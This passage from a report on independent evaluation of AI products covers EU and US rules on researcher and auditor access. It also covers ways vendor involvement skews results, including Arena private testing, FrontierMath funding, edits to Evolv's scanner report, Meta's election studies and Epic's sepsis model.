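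The route to public data has worked better, though not well. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* reports inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. But the Commission has enforced this part of the law, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The DSA is about to apply to a general AI product for the first time. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to request internal data on, for example, how ChatGPT chooses the news sites it cites. The Commission has not settled whether they can also request data on conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.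 Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for including the chat function as a "related system". If the Commission decides against this, researchers will still be unable to request data on most of what people do with ChatGPT.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives independent researchers no comparable right. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but developers may do all of this testing themselves. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

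The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test each model with systemic risk. The company chooses these evaluators. It doesn't need them if it can show that the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call, and found none.

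Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including to its reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not sue evaluators or close their accounts for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow rules much like those in the 2024 safe-harbour proposal. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. As written, this is a much better safe harbour than the ones companies had offered on their own. Its weakness is that the company makes the first judgment about how many evaluators are adequate and who qualifies.

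The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has stronger powers of its own. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough to judge whether a company complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a company that refuses. Outside experts can therefore get compulsory access to a model, but only if the AI Office appoints them and sets the question.

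The Act requires little outside evaluation of ordinary products. It classes hiring software and programs that grade pupils as high-risk, but lets their vendors assess their own compliance. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed one under older laws. Kalkar and colleagues point to another useful provision, which requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build products on them. This lets a school-software company learn about the model inside its app, but doesn't extend the same right to a university studying the app.

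### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required audits of some ordinary AI products since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. An auditor who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the vendor or employer, does not count as independent. The employer or vendor may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

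The auditor's main calculation compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, the rates are 40% and 28%. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one to get an "impact ratio" of 0.70, and does the same for racial and ethnic groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.70 and keep using the tool. But American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as possible evidence of discrimination, so a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure against the employer.

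Compliance appears to be very low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no report may be ignoring the law, but it may also not use an automated hiring tool, or use one that the law doesn't cover. Outsiders can't tell which, and this is the main fault in the law's design.

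The employer first decides whether the law covers its tool, and the city's definition gives it wide discretion. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules narrowed this to tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a person's conclusion. Suppose a program ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50. In practice the program has rejected the other 1,950, but the employer's lawyer can still argue that the recruiter makes the decisions and treats the ranking as one factor among several. An employer that accepts this advice saves the cost of the audit and avoids publishing evidence that applicants could use against it. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, although each further day of use can count as another violation.

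The city could have checked employers' decisions, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years, which is not surprising, since applicants can't complain about software they haven't been told about. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

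A better law would require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement naming the software it uses in hiring and, if it has no audit, explaining why. The statement would take little work to write, and punishing an employer for a false statement would be much easier than punishing one for saying nothing.

### American state laws on outside evaluators

American states have recently begun to legislate about the evaluators themselves. An independent verification organisation is a private body that a state licenses or approves to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list five relevant laws that states enacted in 2026:

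| Law | What it provides | Must any company undergo an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits on catastrophic risks, from 2028 | Yes, large developers of frontier models |
| California SB 813 | State approval for verification organisations | No |
| California AB 1405 | A register of AI auditors, by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot with up to five approved organisations | No |
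| Virginia HB 797 | A study of whether such organisations would be useful | No |

Only the Illinois law requires an outside audit. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not name an authority to approve them. Connecticut instead encourages audits by letting a company that passes one use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. An earlier California law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

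Under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers every six months. A separate discussion draft from June would also protect evaluators from lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct, and override some state laws on AI. Neither had become law by October.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures concern advanced models and catastrophic risks. An Illinois audit may establish that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes still won't know how often it leaves out an allergy. Kalkar and colleagues would require the developer to share its records with the hospital's evaluator, let a neutral arbitrator settle disputes over access, and let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient. The last proposal is particularly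 good, because a company that withheld its records could no longer expect a clean report.

### Making access a condition of purchase

Even where no law requires access, a hospital or school district can make the right to test a product a condition of buying it. A short clause would cover the essentials: "The hospital, and any researcher it appoints, may test the software and publish the results after giving the vendor 30 days to comment. This clause prevails over any other term." The second sentence overrides any benchmark clause in the vendor's standard licence. The buyer should also ask for usage logs, a record of which version ran on which day, and notice of updates.

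Under a law passed in 2020, a state or local agency in Washington State that uses face recognition must require the vendor to provide an API or other technical means for "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of the software's accuracy, including differences between groups of people. If the tests reveal serious unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. The vendor doesn't have to reveal proprietary data or expose itself to cyberattacks, but it is responsible for minimising those risks. Lawmakers elsewhere could adapt this law to reading software or medical products with few changes.

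Larger buyers can demand more from a vendor. If a vendor has 200 hospital customers of equal size, each provides 0.5% of the vendor's revenue, and the vendor can afford to lose one. Sixty hospitals that buy together provide 30%. Small school districts can gain similar power by using a common contract or buying through their state.

Buyers may also have reasons not to use the rights they negotiate. A hospital that finds its expensive new software missing tumours has to explain the purchase and may face lawsuits from patients. A contract is therefore better if it lets outside researchers publish without the hospital's approval each time. Patients' privacy still limits what the hospital can share with researchers.

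### NIST's face recognition tests

Vendors can also choose to take part in public testing without being required to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has tested face recognition programs since 2000 and has accepted new ones continuously since 2017. Vendors from around the world send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers using large collections of visa photographs, police mugshots and other images that the vendors never see. NIST then publishes the results under each vendor's name.

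The vendor decides whether to take part and which program to submit. NIST controls the method, the data and the publication, and charges no fee. This gives NIST far more independence than an evaluator usually gets from a private agreement. Vendors accept it because it helps them sell, since government buyers look at NIST's results and vendors can advertise good ones. With so many competitors in the tables, an absent vendor has to explain why it isn't there, much as the disclosure theory predicts for a market where vendors can easily prove their quality.

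The programme has produced findings that vendors would have been unlikely to publish themselves. In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported how errors varied across demographic groups in 189 programs from 99 developers, using about 18 million images of 8.5 million people. Many of the programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people from some groups than from others. In many programs these errors were most common for people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and least common for eastern Europeans. Several programs developed in China did not have these high error rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data contributed to the problem.

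Amazon did not take part in that study. It said it could not readily submit its cloud-based product to a test designed for software on NIST's own machines. Buyers could have insisted on another form of independent test, but NIST had no power to require one. A vendor can also send NIST a program that differs from the one it sells. Even for the same program, a good score on visa photographs is little evidence of how well it will work with a camera in a dark shop or a guard who trusts every match.

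Face recognition also suits this kind of programme unusually well. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so NIST can score millions of comparisons automatically, and most buyers want to know roughly the same thing. Organisers of a public test of tutoring apps would first have to decide what pupils should learn and how long to follow them, and vendors would have many more grounds for calling a bad score unfair.

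## How a company's involvement can change a study's result

A vendor that takes part in a study can make the result more favorable without falsifying anything. Every study involves choices with no single right answer, and a vendor with a say in them will tend to prefer the options that suit its product, often because it sincerely thinks they are better.

### From the question to the published report

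Suppose a university studies an app that teaches eight-year-olds to read, and the vendor helps plan the study. If the researchers measure only how much pupils improve in a year with the app, they might find a gain of 12 points on a reading test. If they also measure similar pupils without the app, and those pupils gain 10 points, they would find that the app adds only 2. The vendor may prefer the simpler study in good faith, because a study without a second group of pupils is much cheaper.

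The choice of comparison group can also change the result. The 2-point difference is between the app's users and pupils who got no extra help. Pupils who spent the same amount of time reading with a teaching assistant might have gained 13 points, one more than the app's users. When a study compares two products, a vendor can get a similar advantage by proposing an old version of its rival's product.

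If the vendor recruits the schools, it will naturally start with its existing customers, which have working tablets and teachers who like the app. A result that is correct for those schools may be wrong for a school where three pupils share a tablet. The vendor may also ask the researchers to count only pupils who used the app for the recommended 30 minutes a week. Those pupils may have been keener readers to begin with, so the study could overstate the app's effect.

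The vendor usually supplies the app. It may provide a newer or more expensive version than most schools have, or send an engineer to fix a problem within an hour when an ordinary customer would wait a week. If the vendor's staff have seen the reading test, some of its words may end up in the lessons. This can happen unintentionally, because the employee who reviewed the test may also write lessons.

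The researchers also have to decide what counts as success. A test written by the vendor will probably match the vendor's own lessons closely. Researchers can also make the app look successful by measuring many outcomes and reporting the best one. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and the app affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit by luck.

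Once the results are in, the vendor can influence how they are worded. If half the pupils had stopped using an app by spring, the report could instead say that half were still using it, which is equally true but sounds better for the vendor. A vendor that can block publication may also commission three studies and release only the most favorable one, which misleads its customers even if all three were well done.

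### How much luck adds to the best of several scores

The same selection applies to versions of a product, where its effect is easy to calculate. Any test score depends partly on luck, because a different sample of questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a product that answers 80% of questions correctly, a test with 400 questions has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

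Suppose a vendor privately tests ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on separate samples of 400 questions. Any one version has a 16% chance of scoring above 82%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82%. If the vendor publishes only the best score, it can expect to report about 83%, which is about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. With 27 versions, the average excess is about 2 standard errors.

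| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Best score on 400 questions | Best score on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.5% | 80.9% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as the test gets longer. It is also smaller if every version answers the same questions, because the versions then share some of their luck. Testing the winner again on new questions removes the excess, since a version that won by luck will score 80% on average the second time.

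In practice the versions usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the standard error, the top-scoring of 27 versions will be almost 6 points above average. About half of that lead will remain in a second test.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A lead of 50 points means visitors prefer the higher-scoring model in about 57% of the votes that don't end in a tie.

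Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of about two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site, then published only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

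Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that is allowed to publish the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from the noise.

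The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the benefit. According to the operators' *Feedback on Figure 7*, the paper's first simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 versions. The operators objected that this simulation contained no votes. It drew scores from a bell curve, and the width the researchers chose for that curve determined the size of the gain. The operators used real data from the site to estimate a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues then redid their simulation with artificial votes and got about 50 points for 20 versions, although the revised paper's summary of findings still mentions 100 points for 10 versions.

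Most of the remaining gap comes from what each side counted. The operators assumed identical versions, so their 11 points reflect only luck, and a rough calculation supports that figure. With evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000, so the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 or 13 points by luck, respectively. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in strength, so some of their 50 points reflect a better model.

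The operators argue, reasonably, that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. But the winning version is the one that visitors to this website like best, and they may like it partly for its chatty style. It is also unfair to rank one company's best of 27 attempts against another's only attempt. Arena answers that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. By its count, Cohere, the AI company where many of the paper's authors worked, had tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

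Both sides had a stake in the result. Arena's operators had a reputation to defend. Cohere competes on the site, and its researchers began the study after noticing that visitors were seeing Cohere's model less often than models from larger companies.

Arena has since changed its rules, though less than its critics wanted. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test, for example to three at a time. Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until visitors had cast 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still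 allow companies to test several versions and withdraw them.

New votes correct for luck best if Arena counts them separately. If a version gained 13 points by luck in 3,000 private votes and Arena adds 2,000 new votes to those, about 8 of the points remain. If Arena counts only the new votes, none remain on average.

Arena has dealt more firmly with companies that submit one model and release another. In April 2025 it said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly released version to the site. A company that wants a score listed before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ.

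### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A company can raise its model's score on a test by seeing similar questions, even if it never sees the exact ones. Developers whose models compete on Arena receive many of the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, so the result doesn't measure what would happen on the live site. The result is still good evidence that training on similar questions can raise a score much more than it raises general ability.

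FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, which the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI supported the benchmark and had the questions and most of the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of the problems, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support only around then.

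Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set, a part of the test kept back for checking. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. It did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

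In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and this one did not rule out other uses of the problems, such as testing several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. OpenAI's staff denied having used the problems to guide o3's development, and no evidence has emerged that they did. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

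A holdout set of 50 problems is a fairly weak check. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen, its score on the other 50 would have to be about 12% or lower before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. Comparing the two scores could therefore show that a model had memorised the answers, but it probably wouldn't show a smaller advantage from the developer's access to the solutions.

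BusinessGhana reported that the publicly released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had apparently got its higher score of 25% from a version that used more computing power, so the difference isn't evidence of cheating. But customers who had read about the 25% couldn't buy that version.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, errors found in a June 2026 review led Epoch AI to correct or remove 147 of the test's 350 problems (42%). Such errors could give a company with the answer key a further advantage, because it can learn which wrong answers the test will accept. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

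Epoch AI had approached several possible funders, and it says OpenAI provided the money and technical expertise the benchmark needed. But OpenAI could have provided both without seeing the solutions, and Epoch AI could have named its sponsor from the start.

### How Evolv's test report changed

In 2021, Evolv let the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi test its weapons scanner, after refusing to let IPVM do so. The public report, released in 2022, gave the scanner 2.84 points out of 3. A private version gave it only 1.3 for detecting large knives, which it had missed in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could be from about 22% to 63%, though even a 22% miss rate would matter to a school.

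IPVM obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test, mostly emails and drafts. Its *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv paid for the test, probably about $20,000, and that the public report didn't mention the payment. Evolv also drafted the criteria for scoring its scanner, which included such things as working LED lights, and sent the final version the day before the test. Averaging in many easy criteria can hide a serious failure, because a scanner that scores 3 on 19 criteria and 1.3 on knives still averages 2.9.

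The report then went through at least 14 drafts. Evolv's employees used tracked changes to delete the statement that "knives were not consistently detected", along with the 1.3 score. They also changed "will" to "may" in a warning about umbrellas and other harmless objects causing false alarms. The public version also omitted the evaluators' recommendation of full transparency towards potential customers.

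NCS4 told the BBC that it hadn't let Evolv edit the report directly and had used tracked changes to collect feedback. It told IPVM that evaluators approve any changes to their comments, and that such reports are records of observation rather than research or proof that a product works. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to scores, but IPVM found an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete one, which NCS4 left in. Evolv also said it shows the private report to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

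Evolv's usual objection that published details help attackers can't justify changing "will" to "may" in a sentence about umbrellas. NCS4 describes its reports as mere observation, which is hard to reconcile with Evolv's advertising of this one as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party". If Evolv only suggested changes, NCS4 was free to reject them and so shares responsibility for the final text.

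### Meta's election studies

Researchers who control their conclusions can still depend on a company for their questions and data. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began working with outside academics to study how the two services affected that year's American election. Some experiments changed the feed, the stream of posts that an algorithm selects for each user. In others, people stopped using the services. The first four papers appeared in 2023 in *Science* and *Nature*.

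Meta paid for the research, but the project had unusually careful safeguards for independence. The academics accepted no money from Meta and had the final say on study design, interpretation and the framing of the papers. The project also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

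Wagner gave his reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Because the academics weren't its employees, they never had the raw data on individual users, and relied on checking code and watching Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Some academics wanted to design new changes to the feed that might reduce polarisation, but Meta would not allow it, so the studies were limited to existing options, such as showing posts chronologically.

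One team also asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all, then explained that another team had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, and outsiders can't ask precise questions about data they don't know exist.

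Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show small effects. The academics agreed, and the order made practical sense because the experiments were the easiest to analyse. But the first headlines, in 2023, suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for political division, and their readers got an incomplete picture of the project because most of its 17 planned papers were still unpublished.

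NYU summarises one of the 2023 papers as finding that Facebook's algorithm was not a major driver of misinformation during the election. But Meta had introduced emergency "break glass" measures around the election to limit harmful content. Critics argued in a later letter to *Science* that the experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with an unusually cautious version of the normal one. If they are right, the finding may be correct for those weeks but misleading about Facebook at ordinary times. Tech Policy Press adds that the public still knows little about these measures because Meta decides what to disclose.

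But despite the project's faults, these researchers answered questions that a fully independent team could not have studied at the time. Without Meta's cooperation, they could not have changed real users' feeds or linked those users' behaviour on the services to repeated surveys. Wagner also saw no sign that Meta's staff withheld advice on methods. The staff readily suggested improvements, and the academics accepted some of them.

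### When a vendor's help makes a study more accurate

A vendor's engineers know how to set up the product. Suppose a hospital tests a program that looks for tumours, and the program finds 70 out of 100. One of the vendor's engineers notices that the hospital has been sending it compressed images. With full-quality images, it finds 88. The second result is a better measure of what the program can do. But if most hospitals also send compressed images, buyers need to know the first result too, so the study should report both.

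A vendor's complete logs can also improve a study, and they don't always favour the vendor. An evaluator might have results for 800 cases and find that the program got 720 of them right, or 90%. If the vendor's logs include another 200 cases in which the program crashed and gave no answer, it was right in only 72% of all 1,000 cases.

Vendors are also good at finding mistakes in studies of their own products, because they have a reason to look. In the dispute over Chatbot Arena, for example, the operators had an obvious interest in a smaller estimate, but their objection to the first simulation was sound, and the revised simulation is better.

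A vendor's help carries little risk if the vendor would give it regardless of the result and the evaluator can check it. Such help includes the instructions and training that every customer gets, confirmation of which version was running, and complete logs that the evaluator can compare with its own list of cases. A vendor can also safely explain how a feature works or comment on a draft, provided the evaluator is free to ignore the comments and publishes them with the study. Help is riskier when the vendor picks the test cases, marks the answers, tunes the product for the test site or chooses a version after seeing the scores.

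Even accurate corrections can bias a study if they all move the score in the same direction. Suppose an evaluator marks 500 answers and makes 20 mistakes, ten in the product's favour and ten against it. The mistakes cancel out, so the score is right. The vendor then reads the marked answers and reports only the ten mistakes that lowered the product's score. Each correction is justified, but together they leave the score two percentage points too high. The evaluator can avoid this by having someone else re-mark all the answers, or a random sample, instead of only those the vendor disputes.

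## How much sponsored and independent results differ

Researchers have compared sponsored studies with independent ones since the 1990s, mostly in medicine. A later comparison covers school programmes. For AI products, researchers have counted who paid for the published studies of radiology software, and have compared one large vendor's accuracy figures with those of outsiders.

### Drugs and medical devices

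The best-known comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies with others. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

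Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies did (a risk ratio of 1.27). If 50 of 100 independent studies favour a drug, this ratio means that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies do. The confidence interval, from 1.17 to 1.37, corresponds to between 58 and 69 studies. The ratio measures how often results are favourable, not how large the benefit is, so it doesn't mean that sponsored studies overstate a drug's benefit by 27%. Nineteen papers compared the size of the benefit, but they reported it too differently for Cochrane to combine them.

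Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often as independent ones. Some of these conclusions seem to have been more favourable than the data supported, because results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). At that ratio, if results and conclusions agree in 90 of 100 independent studies, they agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. The four papers available on harmful side effects were too imprecise to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed.

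Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and independent studies in how well they assigned patients at random or followed them up, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual quality checks miss whatever causes the gap in results. This is plausible because those checks cover how a trial was run, not whether, for example, the company compared its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Someone who checks only the technical quality of an AI study could miss the same kind of problem.

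*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry paid for entirely and in 80% of those it paid for in part. The first rate is 1.15 times the second, but the paper reports the difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which readers can easily mistake for nearly three times as often. An odds ratio compares the number of favourable results per unfavourable one (about 11.6 against 4.0), so it is much larger than the ratio of the percentages when most results are favourable.

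### School programmes

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, measured how much larger the benefits were in developers' studies than in independent ones, using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of research on school programmes. They counted a study as the developer's if the developer conducted or paid for it.

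Education researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. In studies of the same programme, developers found effects 1.7 times as large as independent researchers did. At that ratio, if independent researchers found an effect of 0.15, developers would find about 0.26. The smaller effect would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 56th, and the larger one would move the pupil to the 60th.

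The comparison within programmes rests on few cases. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft with 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, in which only 18 programmes had both kinds. The draft put the gap within programmes at 80% instead of 70%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that studies didn't always disclose developers' funding and that she often had to ask the researchers about it. A school that relied on the published funding statements would have mistaken some developers' studies for independent ones.

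Some of the gap probably comes from tests the developers wrote themselves. According to EdCentral, Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin later analysed 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies in the same archive. They found larger effects on tests made by people with a possible stake in the programme than on independent tests.

### Radiology software sold in Europe

*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) listed 100 radiology AI products with a CE mark, which a medical device needs before it can be sold in the European Union. For 64 of them, it found no peer-reviewed paper on whether the product worked. The other 36 had 237 papers in total, of which 116 (49%) were independent, meaning the vendor had neither funded nor co-written them.

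In a follow-up also called *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) extended the count to March 2023, when the list had 173 products.

| | 2020 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence on diagnosis by doctors, treatment, patients' health or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Independent papers | 116 of 237 (49%) | 188 of 421 newer papers (45%) |

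The fall in the independent share is small enough to be due to chance. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with any published evidence rose from 39% to 81%, so for many products the first paper came out well after the product went on sale. Hospitals that bought early had to rely on the vendor's claims or on their own tests.

Neither survey compared the results of independent papers with those of other papers, so they don't show that vendors' papers were more favourable. Both classified papers by authors, funding and disclosures, so a paper could count as independent if the vendor had chosen which version to supply but nobody had disclosed this.

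### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

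In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used Epic's sepsis model, published a test of it on about 38,000 stays. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert set at a level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients even though it raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

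Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert level and had not tuned the model to the hospital, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The complaint about tuning may be fair, but the alert level can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients, whatever the alert level.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and left out scores calculated after a clinician had acted, when a warning is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,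 said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had used a definition with little clinical meaning. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before any treatment or tests.

Independent results also varied widely. Among nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across all outside tests, so the best outside result matched the top of Epic's range.

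Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company started work on it in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so one site fell just short of that range and two exceeded it. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

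This agreement is good evidence that a vendor's figures can be accurate. But the test followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model gives no reliable warning for those patients. It still raises many false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

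An accuracy score also doesn't show whether a tool helps patients. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's representative said that one hospital system, MetroHealth, had used the model to give septic emergency patients antibiotics almost an hour sooner. A mediocre predictor could still be worth having if it speeds up treatment that much.

### Epic's other tools

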